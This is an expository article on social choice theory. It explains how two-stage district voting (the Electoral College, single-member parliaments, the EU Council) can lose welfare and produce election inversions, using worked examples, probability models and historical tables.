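# Voting by districts: the efficiency cost of two-stage collective decisions

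## How voting by districts works and what it discards

Many groups make collective decisions in two stages. Voters first decide within separate units, such as states, constituencies or member countries, and a second count then combines the unit results into one outcome. This is how Americans choose their president, British voters choose their government, and European Union countries adopt most of their common laws. The alternative is a direct vote, which pools all voters and applies one voting rule to them. The two methods can produce different outcomes because the second count uses only the unit results, not the individual votes. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences combine into a collective decision, examine how much worse off a population can be as a result.

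### The procedure

*The distortion of distributed voting* (Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris, 2019) sets out the model that most later work builds on. Every voter belongs to exactly one district. In the first stage, each district applies a voting rule, called the in-district rule, to its own voters' preferences and picks one option. This option is the district winner (technical papers call it the district's representative). In the second stage, an over-districts rule computes the final outcome from the district winners and the districts' weights. A district's weight is the number of votes its winner counts for in this stage.

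In this model the over-districts rule is a weighted plurality: add up the weights of the districts that picked each option, and the highest sum wins. If district $d$ has weight $w_d$ and picked option $j_d$, the outcome is the option $j$ with the largest value of

$$\sum_{d \,:\, j_d = j} w_d .$$

Other papers change the second stage. *Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris, 2024) allows any over-districts rule, including a lottery among the district winners. *Tight Bounds On the Distortion of Randomized and Deterministic Distributed Voting* (Abam, Kareshki and colleagues, 2025) also covers versions in which the second stage may choose an option that no district picked. *On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) considers only two options, a status quo and a change, and adopts the change if the weights in its favour exceed a threshold.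 This version is the closest to how a legislature or a council of states works.

### Three institutions

In US presidential elections the districts are the 50 states and the District of Columbia. A state's weight is its number of seats in the House of Representatives plus two for its senators. California has 54 of the 538 electoral votes and Wyoming has 3, according to the National Archives' *Distribution of Electoral Votes*. Forty-eight states and the District of Columbia use a winner-take-all rule, which gives their whole weight to the candidate with the most votes there. Maine and Nebraska give two electoral votes to the statewide winner and one to the winner of each congressional district, and in 2024 both states split their electoral votes.

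The Electoral College fits the model well but not perfectly. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues describe the weights as proportional to state size, which is only roughly true, since the two votes each state gets for its senators make up two thirds of Wyoming's weight and under 4 percent of California's. The second stage also requires 270 votes rather than a plurality, and if no candidate gets them, the House chooses the president with one vote per state delegation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Electoral College* (2026). This happened after the 1824 election. Electors cast the electoral votes, and only some states legally bind them to the state's result.

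The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact would depart further from voting by districts. Member states would give all their electors to the candidate with the most votes nationwide, whatever the result at home. Electors would still meet and vote, but the procedure would amount to a direct plurality vote. In November 2026 the campaign group National Popular Vote (2026) counted 18 states and the District of Columbia as members, with 222 electoral votes, 48 short of the 270 needed for the compact to take effect.

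In a parliament of single-member seats, every district has equal weight. Each of the 650 British constituencies elects the candidate with the most votes, and the party with the support of most members governs. In July 2024, the Labour Party won 411 seats with 33.7 percent of the vote, according to the International Foundation for Electoral Systems' results page, *Election for British House of Commons*. Reform UK won 5 seats with 14.3 percent, and the Liberal Democrats won 72 with 12.2 percent. Labour received about 23,600 votes per seat, compared with about 823,500 for Reform.

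Applying the model to a parliament means treating the parties as the options, which is a stretch. The ballot lists local candidates, and a voter may want a particular local member without wanting that member's party in government. If no party has a majority, the over-districts rule is a negotiation rather than a formula. The outcome can also change without a general election, because a governing party can change the prime minister by changing its leader (Fortune, 2026). Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister this way in July 2026.

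The Council of the European Union, where one minister from each of the 27 member countries votes on laws, weights each country's vote in two ways, equally and by population. About 80 percent of EU legislation needs a qualified majority, which the Council's *Qualified majority* defines as at least 15 countries that together hold at least 65 percent of the EU's population. For 2026, *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) puts Germany at 18.47 percent of the population and Malta at 0.13 percent. The rule favours the status quo because an abstention counts as a vote against. It also favours smaller members in one respect, because a blocking minority must include at least four countries. On the 2026 figures, Germany, France and Italy together hold almost 47 percent of the population, but they cannot block a law that the other 24 countries support. Sensitive matters such as foreign policy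 require unanimity, so the weights don't apply.

The Council departs most from the model in its first stage, because ministers decide how their countries vote on a draft directive without polling citizens. Barberà and Jackson allow for this, since the representative in their model may follow a poll of the population or may be a bureaucrat or dictator who decides quite differently. But if a minister votes against the national majority, any resulting harm comes from a failure of representation inside the country, and it would occur even if the second stage worked perfectly.

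### Values, rankings and two voting rules

Suppose each voter $i$ places a value $v_{ij}$ on each option $j$. The social welfare of an option measures how good it is for the population. It is the sum of these values over all voters, and the best option is the one with the highest sum. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues also require each voter's values to sum to 1, so that nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers. The drawback is that a voter who cares enormously about the decision gets the same total to spread over the options as a voter who barely cares.

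The values are cardinal information. Ordinal information is only the order in which a voter ranks the options. Suppose one voter has values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for options a, b and c, and another has values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0. Both rank b first, then a, then c, although b winning matters much more to the second voter.

Range voting uses cardinal information and picks the option with the highest total value. As a direct vote, it finds the best option by definition if voters report their values honestly. But reporting exact values is hard, and voters can often gain by exaggerating, which is why most rules in practical use are ordinal. The most common is plurality voting, which picks the option that the most voters rank first and ignores the rest of each ranking.

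### Seven voters in three districts

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues illustrate the model with seven voters and three options. The voters form three districts, and each district's weight equals its number of voters.

| District | Weight | Voter | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| First | 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| First | 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
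| Second | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Third | 2 | 7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **All** | | | **3.9** | **1.7** | **1.4** |

Option a has by far the highest total, 3.9, so a direct range vote elects it. A direct plurality vote elects b, which three voters rank first, while two voters each rank a and c first. Option b has a total of 1.7, so a's total is about 2.3 times as large.

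If each district chooses by range voting, c wins the first district with 1.2, against 1.1 for a and 0.7 for b. Option a wins the second district with 2.0, against 0 for each of the others, and b wins the third with 1.0, against 0.8 for a. At the second stage, c has a weight of 3 while a and b have 2 each, so c is elected. Its total value is 1.4, the lowest of the three, and the best option's is about 2.8 times as high. Plurality voting inside the districts gives the same three winners and so the same result.

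| Procedure | Elected | Social welfare | Best total divided by elected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct vote, range | a | 3.9 | 1 |
| Direct vote, plurality | b | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Districts, range inside each | c | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Districts, plurality inside each | c | 1.4 | 2.8 |

With range voting in the districts, information is lost when each district reports only its winner. The district counts still contain everything needed to elect a, since the three district totals sum to 3.9 for a and to 1.7 and 1.4 for the other two options. But the reports omit the margins, which were 0.1 in the first district and 2.0 in the second, so the final count uses only the district winners (c, a and b) and the weights.

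Changing the over-districts rule would not solve this problem. Suppose voters 2 and 3 put their whole value of 1 on c, and voters 4 and 5 are nearly indifferent, with 0.34 for a and 0.33 each for b and c. The districts still pick c, a and b, but now c is the best option with a total of 3.06, and a is the worst with 1.78. The second stage receives the same three names in both cases, so any rule without a random element must return the same winner, which is wrong in at least one case. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris call this property locality, and many proofs about how bad two-stage procedures can get rely on it.

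### Three sources of loss

Bad outcomes in district elections come from three separate problems, which have different remedies and which districts don't always cause.

**Rankings leave out intensity.** This loss occurs with or without districts. In an example with three voters, two value option x at 0.51 and option y at 0.49, while the third values x at 0 and y at 1. Option x wins by two votes to one, although its total value is 1.02 and y's is 1.98. If the two voters had cared strongly and the third hardly at all, the ballots would have been identical, but x would have been the right choice. In the seven-voter example, direct plurality fails partly because of the plurality rule itself. Voters prefer a to b by four to three and a to c by five to two, so a rule that compared the options in pairs would have chosen a from the same rankings.

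A two-stage procedure has the same problem as its in-district rule. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris measure loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable welfare and the welfare of the elected option. They observe that the distortion of the whole procedure is at least that of the in-district rule. If all districts are identical, they all pick the same option, and the second stage elects it even if it is a poor choice.

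**Each district passes on only the name of its winning option.** The size of the win is lost even if the districts know every voter's exact values, as the range-voting version of the example shows, and even if there are only two options and all voters care equally. Barberà and Jackson describe a country where 62 percent favour a proposal and 38 percent oppose it, a surplus of 24 percent of the population. A country that splits 51 to 49 has a surplus of only 2 percent but casts the same "yes" vote. If one side wins its districts narrowly and the other wins its districts by large margins, the side with fewer votes overall can win.

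**Weights may not match population.** In the Council of the European Union, each country has one vote on procedural decisions, and a simple majority of 14 countries is enough to pass them. The 14 smallest members hold under 12 percent of the EU's population on the 2026 figures, so they could carry such a vote against governments that represent more than 88 percent. This happens because the votes are not weighted by population, and it could happen even if everyone within each country agreed.

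In the seven-voter example, the weights 3, 2 and 2 match the district sizes, yet the districts still elect the worst option. Proportional weights therefore do not prevent the loss that occurs when districts pass on only the name of their winner, and they are not always the weights that maximise expected welfare. A district's weight is also not the same as its influence. With two options, as Barberà and Jackson point out, weights of 3, 2 and 2 work like weights of 1, 1 and 1, because any two districts outvote the third. With three options and a different winner in each district, the district with weight 3 decides the outcome alone, whereas equal weights would produce a three-way tie.

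The Electoral College combines all three problems. Voters mark one candidate, so they cannot show how strongly they prefer that candidate. Nearly every state gives all its electors to one candidate, and the two electors each state gets for its senators give small states disproportionate weight. The interstate compact would address the second and third problems but leave the ballot unchanged.

### Why the direct vote is a benchmark and not an ideal

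A direct vote is the natural comparison because it removes the districts and changes nothing else. If the districts and the direct vote both use plurality, any difference between the two outcomes comes from the second stage. But the direct vote can itself choose badly, and districts may then happen to do better. Suppose voter 1 of the example moves from the first district to the second, and the weights are adjusted to the new district sizes of 2, 3 and 2. Under plurality, the second district then picks a by two votes to one, and a wins the election with a weight of 3. The two-stage procedure now elects a, worth 3.9, while the direct plurality vote still elects b, worth 1.7. Only direct range voting with honest values always maximizes social welfare, and no large electorate votes that way.

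One can also dispute total welfare as a measure, because it ignores how satisfaction is spread over districts. Abam and colleagues study alternatives, including the average dissatisfaction in the worst-off district. By that standard, an option that most of the population likes can be a poor choice if one region detests it. For legislatures, *Representation in District-Based Elections* (2026) treats local and statewide representation as two aims that are often in tension. A party's share of the seats may match its share of the vote exactly while many voters live in districts represented by the party they oppose. This tension doesn't arise in a direct vote for a single president, since there is only one office to fill.

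Asking every citizen to vote on every decision would also be a burden. Barberà and Jackson start from the fact that citizens vote occasionally while their representatives vote all the time, which they consider sensible given the work of becoming informed on so many issues. Nobody proposes to put every act of the Council to 450 million people. For such decisions, the direct vote is a hypothetical standard, useful for choosing weights and thresholds, and the practical choice is between one two-stage procedure and another. In a presidential election, however, the voters have already cast their votes, so a direct count would only require adding them up.

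## When the less popular side wins

When there are only two options, the clearest sign that districts have changed an outcome is that the side with more votes nationwide wins fewer electoral votes or seats, and so loses. Miller (2012), in *Election Inversions by the U.S. Electoral College*, calls this an election inversion. Social choice theorists also call it the referendum paradox, because a referendum on the same question would have gone the other way.

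*Rule of the Fewer*, a dissertation on the subject, reserves the term "inversion" for governments that lack even a plurality of the vote. Inversions are rarer than victories without a majority. Labour won the British election of 2024 with 33.7 percent of the vote, which was more than any other party received, so that election was not an inversion.

### How few votes can win

Suppose 101 districts have 101 voters each and equal weight. Option A needs 51 districts, and it needs 51 votes in each of them. It can therefore win with 51 × 51 = 2,601 votes out of 10,201, or 25.5 percent, if it gets no votes at all in the other 50 districts. With $m$ districts of $n$ voters, both odd, the smallest winning share is

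$$\frac{(m+1)(n+1)}{4mn},$$

which approaches one quarter as the numbers grow. A needs just over half the voters in just over half the districts.

The one-quarter limit depends on having two options and districts of equal size. If 51 of the districts had only 3 voters each but still counted equally, A could win with 102 votes out of 5,203, about 2 percent. With three options in the original districts, 35 votes can beat 33 and 33, so 17.5 percent of the total is enough. No real election comes close to these extremes, because they require one side to win its districts by the smallest possible margin and get no votes anywhere else.

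A's margin in a district is A's votes minus B's. With an odd number of equal districts, the side that wins the district with the median margin wins most districts, so the two-stage outcome depends on the median margin. The direct vote depends on the total margin, and therefore on the average. An inversion occurs exactly when the median and the average have opposite signs. In the extreme case above, A's median margin is +1 and its average margin is −49.5.

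### If every voter flips a coin

The simplest way to calculate the probability of an inversion is to assume that every voter chooses between A and B by flipping a fair coin. Social choice theorists call this impartial culture.

A's margin in a district of $n$ voters is then a sum of $n$ independent terms, each +1 or −1. It has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{n}$, and for large $n$ it is close to a normal distribution. Let $X_i$ be the margin in district $i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$, and let $s_i$ be +1 if A wins the district and −1 if B does. Both variables have mean 0 and variance 1, so their correlation is the mean of their product:

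$$\operatorname{corr}(X_i, s_i) = E[X_i s_i] = E|X_i| = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80.$$

The popular vote depends on the sum of the $X_i$ and the district count on the sum of the $s_i$. Because the districts are independent, the two sums have the same correlation as $X_i$ and $s_i$ in a single district. With many districts, the sums are jointly close to normal.

Two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation $\rho$ have opposite signs with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. One can picture them as the shadows of a randomly pointing arrow on two lines that meet at an angle of $\arccos(\rho)$. The shadows disagree in sign when the arrow falls in either of two wedges, each as wide as that angle, out of a full circle of $2\pi$. The probability of an inversion is therefore

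$$\frac{\arccos\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\pi} \approx 0.206.$$

De Mouzon, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *The Theoretical Shapley-Shubik Probability of an Election Inversion*, credit this limit to Hinich, Mickelsen and Ordeshook.

With three districts the last step fails, because a sum of three signs can take only four values. Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002), in *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election*, solve this case with geometry. They treat the three scaled margins as the coordinates of a point in space. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the probability of a set of directions is its share of the surface of a sphere. A wins the first two districts but loses the popular vote when

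$$x_1 > 0, \qquad x_2 > 0, \qquad x_1 + x_2 + x_3 < 0.$$

These conditions define a triangle on the unit sphere with one right angle and two angles of $\arccos(1/\sqrt{3})$. Its area is the sum of its angles minus $\pi$, or about 0.340. There are six such triangles, since either candidate can be the winner and any of the three districts can be the one the winner loses. Together they cover $6 \times 0.340 / 4\pi$, or 16.2 percent, of the sphere's surface.

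The probability of an inversion rises to 18.1 percent with five districts and settles near 20.5 percent in the simulations that Feix and colleagues ran with up to 100 districts. Four districts give only 4.2 percent because they split two against two in three elections out of eight, and a tie doesn't count as an inversion.

### Districts that differ

If each vote is a coin flip, every district is nearly tied. In a district of a million voters, A's share would typically differ from 50 percent by only 0.05 percentage points. In the 2000 US election, by contrast, the Democratic share was below 40 percent in 11 states and above 55 percent in 7.

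Feix and colleagues compare the coin-flip model with three others. In one, A's vote share in each district is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, independently of the other districts. The probability that the less popular side wins is then 12.5 percent with three districts and 14.3 percent with five. Kenneth May proved in 1948 that it approaches one sixth as the number of districts grows.

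The correlation argument gives May's limit. A margin spread evenly between −1 and +1 has a mean absolute value of 1/2 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3}$. The correlation between margins and wins is the first number divided by the second, $\sqrt{3}/2 \approx 0.87$. Its arccosine is $\pi/6$, and dividing by $\pi$ gives one sixth.

The ratio also explains why two such different models give similar answers, which Feix and colleagues at first found strange. The overall scale of the margins cancels out, so only their inequality matters. If A and B won all their districts by the same margin, the correlation would be 1 and there would be no inversions. The more the margins vary in size, the less closely the district count tracks the vote count.

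Neither model gives one side a lead. The other two do:

- **Tilted districts.** The average district share for A is fixed at some level other than 50 percent, and the shares otherwise follow the least informative distribution with that average, known as the maximum-entropy distribution. With an average of 55 percent, the chance of an inversion falls only slowly as districts are added. The model has an obvious fault, which is that it makes far too many districts nearly unanimous.
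- **A narrow band.** District shares are spread evenly over a band that reaches $D$ on either side of its centre, and the centre lies $E$ above 50 percent. Only the ratio $p = E/D$ matters. With three districts and $p$ up to 1/3, the probability is $(1 + 3p^2 - 8p^3)/8$.

The narrow band is the most realistic of the four. When there are many districts in this band, a small lead sharply reduces the chance of an inversion. With 51 districts and a band of 10 points either way, the chance is 7 percent when the average share is 52 percent, and about 1.5 percent when it is 53 percent. With three districts, a small lead gives the majority no protection. At $p = 0.2$ the formula gives a 13.2 percent chance of an inversion, slightly more than the 12.5 percent for an even contest.

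### A swing that all districts share

In all four models, districts vote independently of one another. In real elections, a recession or a scandal moves voters everywhere at once. De Mouzon and colleagues study the opposite extreme, where the whole country shares a single probability $p$, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each voter chooses A with probability $p$. Any two voters then agree two thirds of the time, whether or not they live in the same district.

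In this model, the probability of an inversion falls toward zero as the electorate grows. With $n$ voters per district, it is about $0.131/\sqrt{n}$ for three districts and $0.042/\sqrt{n}$ for 51. With a million voters per district, an inversion occurs in about one election in 7,600 for three districts and about one in 24,000 for 51.

A shared swing moves the median and the average margin by the same amount, so an inversion occurs only if the swing leaves zero between them. In this model, the gap between the two comes entirely from the chance decisions of individual voters, which cancel out in large groups. Measured in percentage points, the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The range of possible swings stays the same, so the chance that zero falls in the gap shrinks at the same rate.

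The constants come from computation, with up to 100 million voters per district in the three-district case. De Mouzon and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ and an upper bound that exceeds it only by a slowly growing factor. They report a proof by Kazuya Kikuchi that the probability goes to zero for any number of districts and any populations and weights.

Even a tiny shared swing makes inversions much less likely. With 51 districts of about two million voters each, letting $p$ vary by 0.037 percentage points on either side of 50 percent cuts the chance of an inversion from 20 percent to 4 percent.

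| Model | Three districts | Many districts |
|---|---|---|
| Every voter flips a coin | 16.2% | 20.6% |
| Independent districts, any share equally likely | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Tilted districts, average share 55% | close to the even contest | falls slowly |
| Narrow band, $E/D = 0.2$ | 13.2% | 7% with 51 districts |
| One shared swing, a million voters per district | 0.013% | 0.004% with 51 districts |

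The inversion rates of 16 to 21 percent apply to contests with no favourite, not to all elections. Feix and colleagues therefore make the fairer comparison with close races. Their models predict about two inversions among the ten closest US presidential elections up to 2000, and there were three. The agreement is reasonable, but ten elections are too few for a strong test.

The shared-swing model accounts for the fact that most elections aren't ties, but it treats districts as random samples from one national population. Utah and Vermont vote differently for lasting reasons, and the difference doesn't average out as their populations grow. When districts have their own political leanings, the gap between the median and the average can be several percentage points in an electorate of any size. A useful estimate must include a national swing and persistent local differences, both measured from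 election results.

### The American record

Four US presidents since 1836 have taken office after losing the popular vote. The table counts electors as their states pledged them.

| Year | Elected | Electoral votes | Opponent | Electoral votes | Opponent's popular lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1876 | Rutherford Hayes | 185 | Samuel Tilden | 184 | 3.0 |
| 1888 | Benjamin Harrison | 233 | Grover Cleveland | 168 | 0.8 |
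| 2000 | George W. Bush | 271 | Al Gore | 267 | 0.5 |
| 2016 | Donald Trump | 306 | Hillary Clinton | 232 | 2.1 |

In the 1824 US presidential election, Andrew Jackson led in both popular and electoral votes but lacked an electoral majority, so the House of Representatives decided the election and chose John Quincy Adams. Some lists of elections won by the less popular candidate include this one, but the electoral count did not itself reverse the two candidates' order in the popular vote.

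The 1960 election is harder to classify. John Kennedy is usually listed as the narrow winner of the popular vote, but some Democratic electors on the Alabama ballot opposed him. *Inversions in US Presidential Elections* (Geruso, Spears and Talesara, 2019) cites the political scientist Brian Gaines's argument that more than 175,000 Alabama votes went to such electors. That is more than Kennedy's national lead, so Richard Nixon may have been the more popular candidate.

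In both elections since 2016, the winner of the popular vote also won the Electoral College. In 2020, Joe Biden won the popular vote by 4.5 points and the Electoral College by 306 to 232. In 2024, Donald Trump won the popular vote by 1.5 points and the Electoral College by 312 to 226. There have been four inversions in the 48 elections since 1836, or about 8 percent.

In the 2020 presidential election, Biden won the national vote by about 7 million but carried Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by only about 43,000 votes combined. If he had lost all three, the electors would have tied at 269 each and the House would have chosen the president.

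In the Electoral College, the counterpart of the median district is the state that brings the winner to 270 electoral votes when states are ranked by margin. In 2020 this was Wisconsin, which Biden won by 0.6 points, almost 4 points less than his national lead. In 2024 it was Pennsylvania, which Trump won by 1.7 points, nearly the same as his national lead. The large Republican advantage of 2020 had almost disappeared.

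The popular vote total under the Electoral College also differs somewhat from what a direct election would produce, because campaigns concentrate on competitive states and people elsewhere have less reason to turn out. Gore led the popular vote by half a point in 2000, so nobody can be certain that he would have won a direct election.

### How likely inversions were

Four cases are too few to show whether inversions are flukes. Geruso and colleagues approach the problem by simulating elections that could have happened. They model party vote shares in each state $s$ and election $t$ as

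$$V_{st} = \alpha_s + \gamma_t + \phi_{st} + X_s\delta_t .$$

Here $\alpha_s$ is the state's usual level of support for the party, $\gamma_t$ is a national swing and $\phi_{st}$ is a state-specific shock. These shocks can be correlated across similar states, such as those in the same region or with similar levels of education. The researchers estimate the size of the shocks from actual results, simulate 100,000 elections from each model, and compare the popular vote with the electoral count in each election.

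They estimate the model separately for periods in which the same two parties competed and the geography was fairly stable. The estimated chance of an inversion in an election decided by one percentage point or less is nearly the same in every period.

| Period | Chance of an inversion within one point |
|---|---|
| 1836–1852 | 39% |
| 1872–1888 | 44% |
| 1916–1932 | 40% |
| 1936–1956 | 43% |
| 1988–2016 | 42% |

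One percentage point of the popular vote was about 1.3 million votes at 2016 turnout. In presidential elections since 1916, a candidate who won the popular vote by two points or less had an estimated 33 to 36 percent chance of losing the presidency. A modern Democrat who wins the popular vote by 3 points still has a 15 percent chance of losing.

The main worry about such estimates is that they rest on only eight elections, from 1988 to 2016. Geruso and colleagues respond by varying almost all their assumptions. In some versions they replace the statistical distributions with reshuffled real results. In others they leave out the years with actual inversions, or give all third-party votes to one of the main parties. Across 109 versions for the modern period, the chance of an inversion when the popular vote is within one point is at least 40 percent, with a median of 43 percent.

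This stability is partly a matter of logic. In the modern period, Republicans win about 65 percent of simulated elections in which they narrowly lose the popular vote. They must also win about 65 percent of those in which they narrowly win it, because a few votes nationwide hardly change the electoral count. Democrats win the remaining 35 percent or so of those elections by inversion. The average of the two inversion rates is 50 percent, whatever the partisan advantage. At an exact tie, any districted system gives an even chance of an inversion, provided a party's chance of winning doesn't jump suddenly at 50 percent of the vote.

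The chance falls slowly from there. It still averages above 40 percent within one point and about 35 percent within two. If the states tracked the national vote closely, it would drop to almost nothing within a fraction of a point.

The historical count fits these estimates. Six elections since 1836 had a margin of less than one percentage point, and two of them were inversions, or three if 1960 counts. At a rate of 40 percent, the expected number is 2.4. For an election of unknown closeness, the chance of an inversion is much lower, at 5.9 percent in a version of the model estimated on the elections from 1964 to 2016. In a summary for VoxEU, the same researchers put the chance of voting in at least one inversion over 60 years at 80 percent or more, if elections stay as close as in recent decades.

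The party that benefits from inversions has changed much more over time than how often they occur. After the Civil War, Democrats had the advantage, even though no Democrat has ever won the presidency through an undisputed inversion. In the modern models, between 62 and 93 percent of inversions favour Republicans, but that advantage nearly disappeared in 2024.

### What happens when the rules change

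Popular accounts blame inversions on the two electors that each state gets for its senators, and some evidence from individual cases supports this. Feix and colleagues calculate that without those electors, Gore would have won in 2000 by 225 to 211. In 2016, however, Trump would still have won without them, by 246 to 190.

Over many elections, however, this change barely affects the number of inversions. Geruso and colleagues recount their simulated votes for the modern period without the senatorial electors. The chance of an inversion when the popular-vote margin is within one point falls from 42.4 to 41.6 percent. Removing these electors prevents some inversions that favour Republicans and creates others that favour Democrats.

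A second change would divide each state's electors in proportion to its vote, rounded to whole electors. Under this rule Gore would have received 12 of Florida's 25 electors in 2000 instead of none. Proportional division does more to bring the electoral and popular votes into line in the modern period, but it helps less in earlier ones. For elections before the Civil War, the chance that the less popular side wins a race decided by one point or less stays at 35 percent or higher under either change or both together.

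Inversions persist partly because of rounding. With only 538 electors, a state's share of them can't exactly match its share of the population, and a small state has too few electors to divide them in close proportion to its vote. To measure this effect, Geruso and colleagues drop the senatorial electors, divide the rest proportionally, and enlarge the House of Representatives to as many as 10,000 seats. The chance of an inversion when the popular vote is within one percentage point falls sharply, but not below about 10 percent.

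The remainder comes from the difference between residents and voters. States receive electors according to their population at the last census, including children and non-citizens, but the popular vote counts only people who vote. In 2016, votes cast equaled 29 percent of the population in Texas and 55 percent in New Hampshire. An elector from Texas therefore represented fewer votes than population figures would suggest.

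After Reconstruction, Southern states suppressed the votes of Black citizens but still received electors for them. In 1888, votes cast equalled 7 percent of the population in South Carolina and 26 percent in Colorado. As a result, white Southern voters, most of whom were Democrats, controlled more electors per vote. Dividing electors proportionally in this period would have made the system more lopsided by removing a distortion that partly offset the Democrats' advantage.

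These recounts hold votes fixed, although parties would campaign differently under different rules. When Geruso and colleagues roughly model that response, the reformed systems tend to produce somewhat more inversions than in the simple recounts. Only a national count, which the interstate popular vote compact would bring about in practice, rules out inversions.

### Inversions in parliaments

Parliamentary systems with single-member seats have no senatorial electors, and their districts are usually similar in size. They produce inversions anyway.

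| Election | Most votes | Seats | Most seats | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1951 | Labour, 48.8% | 295 | Conservatives, 48.0% | 321 |
| Britain, February 1974 | Conservatives, 37.9% | 297 | Labour, 37.2% | 301 |
| New Zealand, 1978 | Labour, 40.4% | 40 | National, 39.8% | 51 |
| Canada, 1979 | Liberals, 40.1% | 114 | Progressive Conservatives, 35.9% | 136 |
| New Zealand, 1981 | Labour, 39.0% | 43 | National, 38.8% | 47 |
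| Canada, 2019 | Conservatives, 34.3% | 121 | Liberals, 33.1% | 157 |
| Canada, 2021 | Conservatives, 33.7% | 119 | Liberals, 32.6% | 160 |

When the more popular party loses, it is usually because it won its strongholds by far more than it needed. In 1979, the Canadian Liberals won more than 60 percent of the vote in Quebec and nearly all of its seats, but they were much weaker in the west. In 2019, the Conservatives had the same problem, with 69 percent of the vote in Alberta. Surplus votes in strongholds raise a party's average margin across districts without changing its median margin.

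Most of these cases are weaker examples than the American ones. Britain's 1951 election was close to a two-way choice, since Labour and the Conservatives together won almost 97 percent of the vote. But in Canada in 2019, about a third of voters supported neither the Liberals nor the Conservatives, so the Conservatives' narrow lead does not show that most voters preferred a Conservative government to a Liberal one. Third-party votes also complicate the New Zealand elections. In 1981, Social Credit won about a fifth of the vote but only two seats. Since 1996, New Zealand has used a proportional system in which the national party vote largely determines how many seats each party gets.

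Inversions can also affect control of a legislature without deciding who governs. In 2012, Democratic candidates for the US House of Representatives received over a million more votes than Republicans, but Republicans won 234 seats to the Democrats' 201. The way district boundaries were drawn and the concentration of Democratic voters in cities both contributed to that result.

A less familiar example, described by Feix and colleagues, is the joint council of Caen and 17 neighbouring French towns, to which each town sends representatives. In 2001, left-wing parties won 54.3 percent of the vote across the area but only 26 of the 70 seats. The right won Caen, which alone had 26 seats. It also won Hérouville with 44.2 percent of the vote, because two left-wing lists refused to merge. The Hérouville result was a failure of plurality voting within the town, and could have happened even if the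 town had not belonged to the joint council.

Unequal representation adds to the risk in some countries. Norway deliberately gives rural counties extra weight. When Geruso and colleagues wrote, India still divided parliamentary seats among its regions by the 1971 census, although populations in the north and south had since grown at very different rates.

### Inversions and social welfare

An inversion is not the same as a loss of social welfare, because votes leave out how much people care.

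Nine voters are divided into three equal districts. The first two districts each have two supporters of A and one of B, and the third has three supporters of B. A wins two districts to one, although B has five votes and A has four. If every voter values the preferred option at 1 and the other at 0, social welfare is 4 under A and 5 under B, so the inversion lowers welfare. If B's supporters are instead nearly indifferent, valuing B at 0.6 and A at 0.4, while A's supporters keep the same values, social welfare is 6 under A and 3 under B, so the inversion doubles welfare.

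More generally, let $M$ be the number of voters in the majority and $L$ the number in the minority. Let $g_M$ and $g_L$ be the average amounts by which each group values its own option above the other. An inversion reduces social welfare only if

$$M g_M > L g_L .$$

In a close election, the less popular side's victory can be the better outcome by this measure even if its supporters care only slightly more on average. In 2016, a difference of 5 percent between Trump's supporters and Clinton's would have been enough. Nobody knows whether Trump's supporters did care more, and Clinton's could just as well have cared more.

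Inversions still aren't a way of protecting people with strong preferences, because the electoral count doesn't measure intensity either. A side benefits from having its supporters in the right places, and there is no general reason to expect those supporters to care more. If intensity is unrelated to which side a voter is on, inversions reduce welfare on average, though a close one reduces it only slightly. Someone who thinks every vote should count equally, however strongly the voter feels, also has a reason to object to inversions that doesn't depend on welfare.

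Districts can also reduce welfare when the majority gets its way. Suppose again that there are three districts of three voters, all using range voting. The six voters in the first two districts value A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, while the three voters in the last district value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins each of the first two districts by 1.8 to 1.2 and loses the last by 3 to 0. A is therefore elected, and six of the nine voters prefer it, so there is no inversion. But social welfare is 3.6 under A and 5.4 under B, and a direct range vote would have chosen B. The loss occurs because the districts' margins are discarded, and it would not appear in a record of inversions.

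A count of inversions also doesn't reflect their size. An election whose winner lost the popular vote by 500 votes adds as much to the count as one whose winner lost it by 5 million. If all voters care equally about the outcome, the welfare loss is proportional to the majority deficit, which is the number of voters by which the majority exceeds the winning side. The loss in the second election is then 10,000 times as large as in the first.

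## The worst-case welfare loss when voters value many options

The majority deficit measures the harm done by districts when there are two options and everyone cares equally. When there are more options, or some voters care more than others, we have to compare the total value voters place on each option. The standard measure is distortion. Procaccia and Rosenschein defined it in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (2006) for direct votes in which voters rank the options, and Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues extended it to districts.

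### Distortion with and without districts

Let $SW(j)$ be the social welfare of option $j$. If a voting rule $f$ elects option $f(v)$ when the voters' values are $v$, its distortion is

$$\sup_{v} \frac{\max_j SW(j)}{SW(f(v))},$$

where the supremum covers every possible electorate. A distortion of 5 means that the elected option always has at least a fifth of the best possible welfare, and that some electorates come as close to a fifth as one likes. For a two-stage procedure with $k$ districts, the worst case also covers every way of dividing the voters among the districts.

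The ratio would be unbounded without a limit on values, because one voter could value a losing option arbitrarily highly. The model therefore keeps the rule that each voter's values sum to 1, a convention that *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) still uses. With $m$ options, an indifferent voter values each at $1/m$, and a voter who cares about only one option values it at 1.

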